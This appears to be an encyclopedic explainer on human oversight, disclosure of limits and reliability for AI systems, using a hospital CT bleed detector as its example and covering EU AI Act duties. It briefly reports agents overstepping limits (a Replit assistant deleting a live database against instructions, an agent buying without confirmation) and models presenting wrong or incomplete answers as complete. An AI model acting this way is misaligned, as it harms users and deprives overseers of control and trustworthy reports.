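# Human oversight and transparency about limitations as design requirements for reasoning AI systems

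## What are the three requirements, and what systems do they apply to?

Human oversight and transparency about limitations are design requirements for artificial intelligence (AI), so the people who build and use a system have to plan for them, as they do for speed or cost. Oversight means that people should be able to watch the system, correct it and stop it. Transparency means that the developer and the system should disclose what the system cannot do. These two usually come with a third requirement, that the system should work reliably within a stated range of tasks, because nobody can disclose or supervise a system's failures without first saying what it is supposed to do.

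Researchers have studied for decades how people supervise automated aircraft, nuclear plants and production lines. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) apply that work to AI. The European Union's AI Act requires oversight of high-risk systems. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) note in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that companies that sell chatbots warn users that answers may be wrong and tell them to check.

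### Chatbots, reasoning models and agents

A large language model is a program trained on enormous amounts of text to predict the next word. Early chatbots let users type questions to such a model in a chat window. The model began its reply immediately, so its first words were already part of the answer.

A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through intermediate steps before it gives an answer. The text of those steps is called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought. Writing it takes extra computing power on every question, but it improves results on problems that break into parts, such as those in mathematics and programming.

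The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, compares a model without reasoning and a reasoning model on a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives high up before somebody grinds it, and stays dry before somebody drowns it. The model without reasoning answered "sugar cube" and justified this line by line, without expressing any doubt. The reasoning model first wrote out what each line might mean, tried a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and settled on the coffee bean. Just before choosing, it wrote a muddled sentence in which the pencil and the candle also fit well. Readers can learn something from such a trace about how the model reached its answer, though how much is disputed.

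Both of these models only produce answers, whereas an agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as files, code and the web. Developers build an agent by adding software that connects a model to these tools, so that the model can make a plan, take a step, look at the result and choose the next step. If a chatbot misunderstands a request for a trip to Naples, the user gets a bad itinerary, but an agent may already have bought the tickets. Mitchell and colleagues list possible failures such as agents silently deleting files, making private data public or sending money without permission. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with contributors from 13 countries, treats this ability to act as the one important difference between agents and earlier generative models.

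The requirements apply to whole systems, not just models. ChatGPT, for example, is a system in which OpenAI combines several models, such as GPT-5, with a chat window, web access and other software. Any of these parts can contain a fault or the remedy for one.

### A running example: bleeding on a head scan

Bleeding inside the skull is a life-threatening emergency, and the first test is usually a CT scan of the head, which images the brain with X-rays. Someone has to read the scan quickly, but *Diagnostic Accuracy and Time Efficiency of Artificial Intelligence for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection* links late reports to night shifts, surges in patients and short staffing.

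Suppose a hospital buys an AI tool like the one Gaube and colleagues use as a worked example. For each scan, the tool highlights suspect regions and gives a probability of bleeding. A radiologist, the doctor who interprets scans, reviews the images and the tool's output and makes the diagnosis. A senior radiologist audits decisions, and a clinical safety officer watches for drift, a loss of accuracy over time as patients, scanners or routines change. Under EU law, the company that developed the tool is the provider and the hospital that uses it is the deployer.

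*Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* describes an existing product like this. It lays its markings over the scan and, depending on the set-up, can also help decide which scans doctors read first.

The requirements take their simplest form in such a tool because it does one narrow job and writes no reasoning trace. The hospital could extend it by adding a reasoning model that drafts the radiologist's report from the scan and the patient's file, and later an agent that reorders the queue, books a follow-up scan and pages the surgeon.

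### Disclosure of limits

A system's limits must be stated in two places, and an outsider can check each separately. One is the developer's documents. For a language model, the main document is the system card, the developer's published report on the model's abilities, test results, risks and known limits. For the CT tool, it is the instructions that come with the product. The document passes if a stranger could learn from it which inputs make the system fail, and how often. A statement that the tool missed three in ten bleeds smaller than five millimetres (the figures are invented) would meet this test, but a general warning that it may make mistakes would not.

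The other place is the single answer, where the failure to guard against is hallucination, a plausible false statement that a model presents as fact. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) report asking three popular chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. Each gave a different wrong answer, one of them "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth". The chatbots should have abstained, which means declining to answer, or saying "I don't know", because the answer is too uncertain or the question cannot be answered. In the hospital, a model that hallucinates might write in its draft report that the bleeding has not grown since the previous scan, when there was no previous scan. A model that abstains would leave that line blank and explain why.

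A tester can check for this by including unanswerable questions in a test and counting how often the system declines to answer them. The tester also has to count how often it declines questions it could have answered, because a system that always declines would avoid hallucinating but be useless.

Many systems attach a confidence level to their outputs, and users can rely on it only if it is calibrated, meaning that it matches the system's actual accuracy. Suppose the CT tool assigns an 80% probability of bleeding to 200 scans in a year. If 160 of them (80%) show bleeding, the tool is well calibrated at that level. If only 120 do, it is overconfident, and a radiologist who takes the number at face value will expect 40 bleeds that are not there. Sorting past outputs by stated confidence and comparing each group with what doctors eventually found shows whether the tool is calibrated.

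To be useful, a well-calibrated detector must also separate scans with bleeding from those without. *Diagnostic performance and confidence of an optimized deep-learning algorithm* (Tombach, Krompaß and colleagues, 2026) tested a detector on 2,960 head scans, of which 10.5% showed bleeding. A program that gave every scan a probability of 10.5% would have been perfectly calibrated, but it would not have helped radiologists identify the scans with bleeding. If a detector is well calibrated and can separate the two groups, the hospital can set sensible thresholds. It might have the tool mark scans between 20% and 80% as "uncertain" and leave them to the radiologist without a verdict, which is another form of abstention.

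### Reliability within an operating domain

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines reliability as a system's consistent performance of its intended function under the conditions its designers had in mind. Those conditions need to be written down as part of an operating domain, which is the set of tasks, inputs and conditions for which somebody claims the system is reliable. For the CT tool, the domain might be head scans of adults, taken without contrast dye on listed types of scanner to look for fresh bleeding. It should also name the kinds of bleeding. *Development and evaluation of a deep learning-assisted diagnostic support system* separates five: bleeding in the brain tissue, in the brain's fluid-filled chambers, and at three different depths between brain and skull. Small bleeds of any kind are hard to see.

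Within the domain, the provider has to commit to error rates, which for a detector are usually given as sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of scans with bleeding that the tool flags, and specificity is the share of scans without bleeding that it does not flag. If a tool with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity is run on 1,000 scans, 100 of which show bleeding, it flags 90 of the bleeds and misses 10. It also wrongly flags 45 of the 900 scans without bleeding, so one in three of the 135 flags the radiologist sees is a false alarm. Anyone with a set of scans and confirmed diagnoses can do the same count to check the provider's claim. For a hospital, the most important check is the one on its own patients.

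A general-purpose reasoning model is harder to characterize because its users may ask it anything. It may also answer the same question differently on different days, so a test has to repeat questions as well as vary them. Agents are harder still because, as Mitchell and colleagues point out, no developer can list in advance every sequence of actions that a flexible agent might take. In such cases the deployer can still set a narrower permitted use than the provider did. The hospital could allow the reasoning model only to draft reports on adult head scans, and hold it to an error rate on that task.

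### Human oversight

An overseer is a person assigned to monitor an AI system and intervene when needed. In the hospital, that could mean correcting a wrong flag, taking over a scan from the tool, or switching the tool off for the night. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by its result, so effective oversight here means human monitoring and intervention that measurably lowers the likelihood or severity of harm, and naming an overseer on an organisation chart doesn't prove that it is happening. To test it, a hospital could add scans with known wrong outputs to the radiologist's queue and count how many the radiologist catches. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) proposes also measuring how much time and mental effort this takes, and whether the problems are actually corrected afterwards.

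Such a test would detect automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong. For example, a radiologist sees a faint grey rim along the skull but moves on because the tool flagged nothing. Without the tool, the radiologist might have looked again.

The overseer also depends on the system's monitorability, which is how well a person can tell from its actions, outputs and reasoning trace what it is doing and whether it works as intended. The CT tool shows a highlighted region and a number. An agent that has worked for an hour produces a log of hundreds of steps, which contains more information, but the overseer is much less likely to see all of it.

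The effect of human oversight depends greatly on where the person is in the process. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the three usual positions and the drawbacks of each.

| Position | What the person does | In the hospital | The cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Approves each decision before it takes effect | A radiologist signs every diagnosis | Slow; under pressure, approval becomes a rubber stamp |
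| On the loop | Monitors, and steps in when something looks wrong | The tool reorders the queue; a radiologist can move scans back | Relies on attention, which fades |
| Over the loop | Sets goals and limits, then reviews results in bulk | The safety officer sets the score that triggers a flag and reads the monthly miss rates | Harm to a single patient comes to light late |

People use these phrases loosely, and "in the loop" often covers a manager who could in theory overrule a hiring program but never has to look at it. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, offer a clearer test based on what happens if the person does nothing. The person is in the loop if the process stops and on the loop if it continues. For example, a radiologist is in the loop if a tool waits for their click before it alerts the surgeon. They are on the loop if the tool alerts the surgeon after sixty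 seconds unless the radiologist cancels, although the two screens may look almost identical. Reviewing last month's results can change only future decisions.

Baum and Laux deny that someone at an approval gate who clicks "approve" without judging is overseeing anything. They reserve the word "oversight" for a person who is prepared for the job and able to step in from outside the process. Mitchell and colleagues use the word more widely and count approval as a common form of oversight. The wider usage is more practical, provided that the person approving does judge. The same person often both approves the result and watches for faults in the tool. For example, the radiologist who signs the diagnosis is also expected to notice when the tool has gone wrong, after its markings have already influenced the first look at the scan. That is a good reason to have a senior radiologist check separately.

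Each position also limits what a person can notice. With the paging agent, a doctor who approves the plan "alert surgery if the bleed is large" cannot tell that the agent will look up the wrong surgeon's number. A doctor who has to confirm every step would be shown the number but might miss the error among hundreds of harmless entries.

### How the requirements depend on each other

In the example of 1,000 scans, the tool's ten missed bleeds are among the 865 scans it did not flag. A radiologist who checks only the flagged scans can rule out all 45 false alarms but will find none of the missed bleeds. To look in the right place, the radiologist has to know that the tool misses one bleed in ten and, ideally, which kinds it misses. If the provider has disclosed that most of them are thin bleeds along the skull, the radiologist can look there first on every unflagged scan. Without that disclosure,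 the radiologist has to search every part of those scans with equal care, which is hard to do on a busy night.

Disclosure without oversight is no better. Even if the sentence about thin bleeds is accurate, prominent and backed by a good test, it won't protect patients if it is filed away in the purchasing department, or if the radiologist has read it but has forty scans waiting and no time for a second look. Someone needs the responsibility, time and authority to act on it.

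Human oversight and transparency about limitations both depend on the operating domain. If the hospital starts to use the tool on children, the published error rates no longer apply to the cases the radiologist is supervising, and the tool's confidence scores may no longer mean the same thing. The hospital also has to report problems to the provider. If the safety officer finds that misses have doubled since the hospital replaced a scanner, the provider needs to be told so that it can correct the documents. Until it does, the hospital should take that scanner off the list of scanners the tool may be used with.

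## Why ask this of systems that already reason well?

The case for requiring disclosure, a stated operating domain and human oversight rests on five premises:

1. Failures are hard to predict. Someone who knows a system's average accuracy often still cannot tell which cases it will get wrong.
2. A wrong answer looks as fluent as a right one, so the reader gets no warning.
3. Some errors cannot be undone.
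4. Someone must answer for the decision, whether or not it was correct.
5. Disclosure and oversight reduce the harm, or make somebody answerable, at a cost worth paying.

Supporters often leave the premise about benefits and drawbacks unstated, and most objections are to that premise. The premises about prediction, fluency and irreversible harm form an argument based on the errors systems make, so it weakens as systems improve. The premise that someone must answer for the decision does not depend on how often systems err.

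None of the five includes the claim that AI cannot reason. A 2025 paper from Apple raised the question of whether it can, and the dispute that followed helps show why the argument doesn't need that claim.

### Apple's puzzles and the replies

Standard mathematics tests are a poor guide to reasoning if a model has already seen the answers in its training data. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) therefore uses four puzzles that can be made harder one step at a time, with a simulator to check every move. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks and 1,023 for ten. In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers must swap ends along a line with one empty space. In River Crossing, client-bodyguard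 pairs must cross in a small boat, and no client may be near another client's bodyguard unless their own is there. In Blocks World, the player moves stacked blocks into a new arrangement.

Shojaee and colleagues mainly compared reasoning models with closely related models that answer directly: Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning on and off, and DeepSeek-R1 against DeepSeek-V3. Each model made 25 attempts at each level of difficulty, with a limit of 64,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. On easy puzzles, the models without reasoning did as well or better and used less text. On puzzles of medium difficulty, the reasoning models did better. On hard puzzles, the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero, though the reasoning models reached zero at a somewhat higher difficulty. As they approached that point, the reasoning models also began to write shorter traces, although they were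 well below the token limit. Putting the solution method for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt did not help. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current approaches may face fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) replied the same month that the test caused much of the collapse. River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, so the models scored zero on impossible puzzles. The Tower of Hanoi test required them to write out every move. When Lawsen asked instead for a short program that would print the moves for 15 disks, several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, nearly always got it right. However, Lawsen ran too few trials for firm statistics and conceded that most models had collapsed before nine disks, although a full answer would have fitted within the token limit up to 12 or 13. Lawsen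 attributes this to the models choosing to cut their answers short. In one replication, a model wrote that it would stop to avoid making the answer too long.

Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, blamed the text-only interface, which denied the models the tools anyone would use for such a job. They also pointed out that a model making each move correctly 99.99% of the time has only a 44% chance of completing the 8,191 moves for 13 disks without an error. But an error rate that low does not explain failures that began at around eight disks, because the same model would complete those 255 moves about 97% of the time. Its success rate would fall below 5% only if it made an error about once every 85 moves.

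Their experiment with tools is more persuasive. Without tools, the reasoning model o4-mini failed River Crossing with five pairs and a boat for three, and in some runs it declared solvable puzzles "logically impossible". Once it could write and run Python code, it solved the puzzle with 20 pairs and a boat for four. Its first plan was wrong, but it simulated the plan, found the fault and switched to another method. GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, had the same tools but ran a flawed plan and presented a complete list of moves that broke the rules. The experiment covered only one puzzle and two models, but it shows that the collapse was not a fixed limit on what such systems can do.

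The same experiment shows why people who rely on these systems would still want safeguards. o4-mini could have confidently told a user that the five-pair puzzle had no solution, without mentioning that the model would do far better with a code interpreter. GPT-4o's list of moves would have looked complete to anyone who did not check it.

AI systems have proved famous conjectures in mathematics, so weak reasoning is no longer a sound basis for requiring human oversight and transparency about limitations. Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, argue that a model that imitates thinking aloud, tests the results and revises them is doing a kind of reasoning, although a brittle one that lacks common sense. They want to retire the description of language models as "stochastic parrots", partly for safety reasons. People who think of a model as a parrot may underestimate it,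 which leaves them more exposed to its risks and less inclined to support regulation.

### Errors that are hard to foresee, notice or undo

These systems are still unevenly reliable. A program can check every line of a formal mathematical proof, but nobody checks a chatbot's answer about a registration deadline before a voter reads it. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reports a large test of such answers before the US midterm elections. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned the test, and the firm Dewey Digital asked seven AI chatbots and search tools questions taken from Google's autocomplete suggestions.

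In an October sample, 13.9% of answers on voting logistics stated a fact that was wrong or out of date. The errors in 5.9% of all answers could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. In September, *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) had reported on a study that classed nearly a third of voting answers as "incomplete or outdated", a broader category that also counts omissions.

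These figures support the premise that failures are hard to predict, at least for an ordinary user. Gardner found that the product mattered more than the question. On voting questions, Claude gave a wrong or outdated answer one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. A voter using one of these products has no reason to suspect such a difference, and could not tell from the error rate which answers were wrong.

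Apple's puzzle experiments produced a similar result, which the replies do not refute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect on the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but failed River Crossing with three pairs, which can be solved in 11. On Tower of Hanoi, it also made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but went wrong before the fiftieth move with 12. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the model had seen few examples of larger River Crossing puzzles in training. If so, users who predict where the model will fail from how hard a task would be for a person will often be wrong.

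In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on two sets of agent tasks and found that reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases, while accuracy rose much more. They distinguish failing predictably from failing rarely. Suppose two agents each handle 90% of a shop's refunds correctly. One fails on every refund in a foreign currency, and the other fails on one refund in ten for no visible reason. The shop can send foreign refunds to staff and trust the first agent with the rest. With the second agent, it has to check every refund or accept the losses.

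The premise is weaker for a narrow tool. If a hospital knows which kinds of bleed its CT detector tends to miss, the detector's failures are predictable as a group, even if no one knows which scan it will misread next.

Mitchell and colleagues review studies in which users took ChatGPT's polished style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. Expertise only partly protects against such misplaced trust, since experienced programmers who supervised coding agents tended to assume that an agent would do what its plan described. But whether wrong answers look like right ones depends on how developers build their products. If a system gave a low confidence level whenever it was likely to be wrong, users could tell those answers apart from the rest.

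The premise about irreversible errors matters most for agents. Rabanser and colleagues cite an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it, and an OpenAI agent that made a purchase without the user's confirmation. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that most agent failures are harmless and a few are catastrophic. Because an average success rate hides the catastrophic ones, Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score. If safety were included, an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does terrible damage the other 1% would still score well.

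Whether an error can be reversed depends partly on the circumstances. A company with a recent backup can restore a deleted database, and a shop can take back an unwanted purchase. But nobody can reopen registration for a voter who trusted the wrong date, or recover the hours a patient's bleed went untreated. The risk of irreversible errors therefore justifies strict oversight of particular actions, and a deployer can reduce how many need it by keeping backups and delaying actions that would be final.

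### Someone has to answer for the decision

Suppose a welfare office has a system that decides 100,000 claims a year and gets 99% of them right, a better record than its staff ever had. It still gets 1,000 wrong, and none of those claimants can tell from the accuracy rate whether their own claim was among the mistakes. They need to know that a system made the decision and on what grounds, and they need someone with the power to change it. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, notes that people subject to automated decisions often get neither notice nor a real chance to inspect and challenge them.

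This is an argument for contestability, meaning that the person affected can dispute the result. It goes with accountability, which requires an identifiable person or organisation to explain the decision, correct it and bear the consequences if it was wrong. Both would still matter even if the office cut its errors to ten a year.

Legitimacy also matters, mainly in the use of public power. Judges, social workers and benefits officers apply general rules to particular people. They have to treat like cases alike but also respond to circumstances the rules did not foresee. Green stresses that these duties conflict and that no objective formula determines how to balance them. Such decisions may have no correct answer against which to measure accuracy. Records can show whether a prediction that a defendant would miss a court date was right, but no later event shows whether a judge gave the right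 weight to the defendant's caring for a sick parent. Someone still has to make that judgement, however accurate the prediction, and citizens may reasonably want it to be an official who answers to the public.

The accountability argument supports notice, reasons, appeal and a responsible organisation, but it doesn't show that a person must approve every output. The welfare office could let the system decide routine claims and still give every claimant a hearing before an official. The argument is also weaker where the people affected care mainly about the result. A patient with a head injury wants an explanation if something goes wrong, but would probably not accept more missed bleeds in return for a human decision, whereas a claimant might well accept a few more errors overall in return for a fair hearing. Anyone who relies on accountability alone has to be willing to accept more errors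 in return for human involvement.

### When a human check makes things worse

A person who reviews a system's decisions can correct its errors, but can also overturn decisions that were right. As the system improves, the reviewer has fewer errors to correct and more correct decisions to overturn by mistake. In a hypothetical case, a system makes 20 errors in 1,000 decisions, and a reviewer catches half of the errors but wrongly overturns 2% of the correct decisions. The reviewer removes 10 errors and adds about 20, so the total rises from 20 to about 30.

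In general, if *e* is the system's error rate, *c* the share of errors the reviewer catches and *w* the share of correct decisions the reviewer wrongly overturns, review reduces the number of errors only when

*c* × *e* > *w* × (1 − *e*).

If the system has an error rate of 2% and a reviewer catches half the errors, *w* has to stay below about 1%. If the error rate drops to 0.5%, the limit falls to about 0.25%.

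According to this objection, human review does not necessarily reduce harm, even though AI failures are unpredictable, fluently worded and sometimes permanent. Experiments are needed to measure how often real reviewers do more harm than good, but the arithmetic already shows that adding a person is not always the safe choice.

Overseeing only selected cases can still reduce errors, and disclosure helps identify which cases to review. Suppose the system marks 100 of the 1,000 decisions as uncertain, and 16 of its 20 errors are among them. If the same reviewer looks only at those 100, they catch 8 errors and wrongly overturn about 2 correct decisions, so the total falls from 20 to about 14. The formula also treats all errors as equally serious. A hospital might accept several unnecessary second scans to avoid one missed bleed, so it could be right to keep a reviewer who increases the total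 number of errors.

*Performance (Not) Guaranteed*, an opinion piece by Carchidi from the early period of reasoning models, argues that developers should meet the standard buyers expect of cars and aircraft, and release products reliable enough for their advertised purpose without regular human supervision. A developer who achieved this would remove much of the case for oversight that rests on error. But such a guarantee can cover only a stated operating domain, which is hard to define for a general-purpose model.

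### When oversight excuses a tool that should not be used

Green's objection is more political. Green surveyed 41 policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms, 23 of them laws or bills, and found that they rest on an untested assumption that people can supervise the algorithms. Most of the research Green reviewed suggests that people cannot do this reliably. If they cannot, a rule that permits an algorithm on the condition that a person oversees it allows its use without providing the intended protection.

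A 2020 Washington State law shows how this can happen. It allows state and local agencies to use facial recognition in certain cases, provided that high-impact decisions "are subject to meaningful human review". If the reviewers cannot tell a false match from a true one, this condition does little to protect people the police wrongly identify, but the agency can still cite it when asked whether the tool is safe. The public then scrutinizes the tool less, and the harder question of whether police should have it at all may never come up.

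Green adds that vendors and agencies can shift blame for harm to the front-line worker who was supposed to catch it. The objection therefore bears on two premises. If it is right, oversight does not reliably reduce harm, and assigning a human overseer, the usual way to ensure that someone answers for the decision, can undermine that aim. A caseworker without the time, training or information to judge an algorithm's output is accountable only in name, while the officials who bought the algorithm avoid accountability.

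Green would replace this with "institutional oversight." Before an agency adopts an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, it would have to justify the choice in writing and give evidence that any planned human oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve the justification. If an algorithm violates fundamental rights or does not suit the decision, the agency should not use it even with a person in charge.

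This is a strong objection to any rule that an organisation can satisfy by naming an overseer. It is weaker against a rule that demands effective oversight, since Green also asks for evidence that the overseer makes a difference. Green's definition covers only human judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a particular prediction or decision, so the finding does not show whether people can usefully audit a system's results or shut down an agent that misbehaves.

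### When the duties cost more than they return

Every requirement has drawbacks. Testing costs money, review takes staff time, and a system that abstains leaves some people without an answer they could have used. In one comparison in Gardner's test, 14% of voting questions asked in English produced a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 32% of the same questions asked in Spanish. Not all of these failures were deliberate caution, but a voter who gets no answer is still worse off, and in this case the failures affected Spanish speakers more.

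The objection is that the remedies aren't worth the effort, and it is strongest where errors do no irreversible harm. If checking an answer takes two minutes, checking 1,000 takes about 33 hours. A reviewer who finds 10 errors in that time has spent more than three hours on each. That is well worth the time if the errors are missed bleeds, but plainly unreasonable if they are wrong opening hours for a café, which a customer can discover with a phone call.

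It is harder to decide how much oversight agents need. Mitchell and colleagues say that thorough testing of multi-step behaviour costs too much for most deployers, and conclude that people need to supervise agents while they run. This shifts some of the work from testers to users, and takes up their time and attention. Deployers can reduce that work by letting an agent read files and draft changes freely, and requiring the user's approval only before it deletes something, makes a payment or sends a message.

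## What does the law require?

European Union law requires disclosure, reliability and human oversight, but these duties do not yet apply to systems like the CT tool. The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, sorts systems by risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview describes four levels, from banned practices such as social scoring down to the many systems that pose little or no risk. The disclosure, reliability and oversight duties fall mainly on high-risk systems, the level just below the bans.

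Under the AI Act, a system can be high-risk because of its use or because of the product it belongs to. Annex III lists the uses, which include selecting job applicants, scoring exams, rating creditworthiness and deciding who is eligible for welfare benefits. Annex I lists EU product-safety laws, such as those on toys, lifts and medical devices. AI that is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of such a product, is high-risk if the law requires an outside body to assess the product before sale. Both annexes appear in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

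The CT tool is a medical device, and diagnostic software generally needs an outside assessment, so it is high-risk under Annex I. It might also fall under Annex III if the hospital uses it to reorder the queue, because that list includes "emergency healthcare patient triage systems". The law firm Paul, Weiss notes that the Commission issued draft guidelines on such questions in 2026. A general chatbot that gives a voter the wrong registration deadline is on neither list, because its developer does not intend it to influence votes.

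### What the provider has to disclose

The provider must supply instructions for use, and the European Commission's *Article 13* page lists what they must contain at minimum. They must include the system's intended purpose, the accuracy the provider has tested and buyers can expect, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could change that accuracy. They must also describe the oversight measures and, where relevant, how to collect and read the system's logs. They must include performance figures for particular groups of people and specifications for the input data "when appropriate".

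For the CT tool, the instructions might state that it reads head scans of adults from listed scanners, with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and that it often misses thin bleeds along the skull. A stranger could learn from this which inputs make the tool fail. Article 13 is less strict about reporting how often it fails, because it lets the provider choose the accuracy measure. In the earlier example, the tool was right about 945 of 1,000 scans, so the provider could truthfully report 94.5% accuracy. If a tool never flagged anything, it would miss every bleed, but its provider could still report a similar figure of 90%, because the tool would be right about the 900 scans without bleeding.

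The instructions are also addressed to the deployer. A hospital can receive a complete document that its radiologists never read, and Article 13 gives patients no right to see it.

*Article 15*, as published by the European Commission, requires "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout the system's life. Robustness means that the system copes with errors, faults and inconsistencies in itself or its surroundings. If the system keeps learning after sale, the provider must limit the risk that its biased outputs feed back into later ones. The provider must also protect it against attacks, such as tampering with its training data. Article 15 sets no minimum scores, but it requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and methods of measurement.

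A single minimum accuracy would make little sense for both a bleed detector and an exam scorer, but without one it is hard to say when a tool is too inaccurate to sell. The *Article 15* checklist from Fraunhofer FOKUS, a German research institute, turns the article into yes/no checks, one of which is whether the provider has documented the system's accuracy, error rates and limits. A tool that misses four bleeds in ten could pass that check, and somebody would still have to judge whether 60% sensitivity is "appropriate" for an emergency test. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies further legal shortcomings in the Act's provisions on both subjects.

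### What an overseer must be able to do

Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The European Commission's *Article 14* page lists five things the system must enable the overseer to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

| The overseer must be able to | In the hospital |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for faults | The radiologist knows which bleeds the tool tends to miss and can see if its flags suddenly double |
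| Stay aware of automation bias | Training includes cases in which the tool was wrong and doctors followed it |
| Interpret the output correctly | The radiologist knows that "80%" is the probability of a bleed and not a measure of its size |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output, or not use the system at all | The radiologist can diagnose a bleed that the tool did not flag |
| Intervene or stop the system, leaving it in a safe state | One control turns the tool off and returns waiting scans to the ordinary queue |

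Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the provider can build human oversight measures into the product, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. How much oversight a system needs depends on its risks, its autonomy and where people use it. The article does not generally require a person to approve each output, so a hospital could comply by having a radiologist monitor the system and intervene when necessary.

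The exception is remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of camera footage. Before a deployer acts on a match, at least two competent people must each verify it. If EU or national lawmakers consider this rule disproportionate, they can waive it for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can lead to an arrest.

### What the hospital has to do

The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists the deployer's duties. The hospital must use the tool according to the instructions and assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", as well as the support they need. It must monitor the tool and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If it controls the input data, it must make sure the data suit the tool's purpose. A hospital that fed children's scans to a tool meant for adults would be breaking the instructions.

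Suppose the safety officer finds that misses have doubled on a scanner that the instructions list. If the hospital has reason to think the tool presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and tell both the provider and the public authority that supervises such products. If a missed bleed contributes to a patient's death, that may be a "serious incident", which the hospital must report immediately.

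Article 26 also requires deployers to tell people when a system makes or helps make decisions about them, but only for the uses listed in Annex III. Deployers would therefore have to tell a welfare claimant about the system, but this rule would not require them to tell a patient with a head injury if the CT tool is high-risk only as a medical device.

The Act leaves the deployer free to organise its own staff. It sets no limit on how many scans one radiologist may oversee in a night and no minimum time for each.

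### When the duties begin

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed all of these duties. It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of them would have applied. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now lists 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, instead of 2 August 2026, and 2 August 2028 for AI in the products covered by Annex I, instead of 2 August 2027. Some guidance for companies still gives the old date, including an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP that advised deployers to plan for August 2026 unless the law changed. The duties will apply to the CT tool from 2 August 2028, or from 2 December 2027 if it also counts as an emergency triage system.

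The delay happened mainly because the technical standards were late. A harmonised standard translates a legal duty into specifications, and a provider that follows one can presume that it complies with the duty. Without standards, each provider has to work out alone what "effectively overseen" or "appropriate" accuracy means for its product. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council described the standards, and the national authorities meant to supervise the rules, as still delayed. They told the Commission to have standards and guidance ready in time, but the duties will start on the new fixed dates even if the standards are not ready. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has meanwhile written its own guideline on Article 14.

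Many systems will remain outside the rules for longer. If a provider lawfully sells one unit of a model before the date the rules apply to it, the provider can keep selling that model afterwards without meeting the new duties, as long as the design does not change significantly. A hospital could therefore buy a CT tool in 2029 that does not comply with Article 14. The rule may also discourage improvements, because a provider that redesigns an old tool to catch thin bleeds could then have to meet all the new duties.

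The Commission can also limit the provider's duties for AI in regulated products where product law already gives equal or better protection. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify these cases. Medical-device law might then replace parts of Articles 13 to 15 for the CT tool, but the hospital's duties would stay the same because the provision does not extend to Article 26.

The Omnibus also softened a duty on all providers and deployers, including those without high-risk systems. They previously had to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff knew enough about AI. They must now take measures to support that knowledge, but need not guarantee any particular level of it. Overseers of high-risk systems must still be competent and trained.

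### The right to human intervention under data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, has given people a right to human involvement in some automated decisions since 2018. Under Article 22, people have a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing of their data if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Where the exception is a contract or consent, the organisation must still let the person put their case to a human and contest the result. A law that authorises such decisions must include its own suitable safeguards.

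The AI Act requires providers and deployers to arrange oversight before anything goes wrong, whereas the GDPR gives the affected person a way to challenge a decision. If the welfare office from the previous section let its system refuse claims without human involvement, it would need a law authorising this. The claimants could invoke Article 22 of the GDPR even if the system was accurate.

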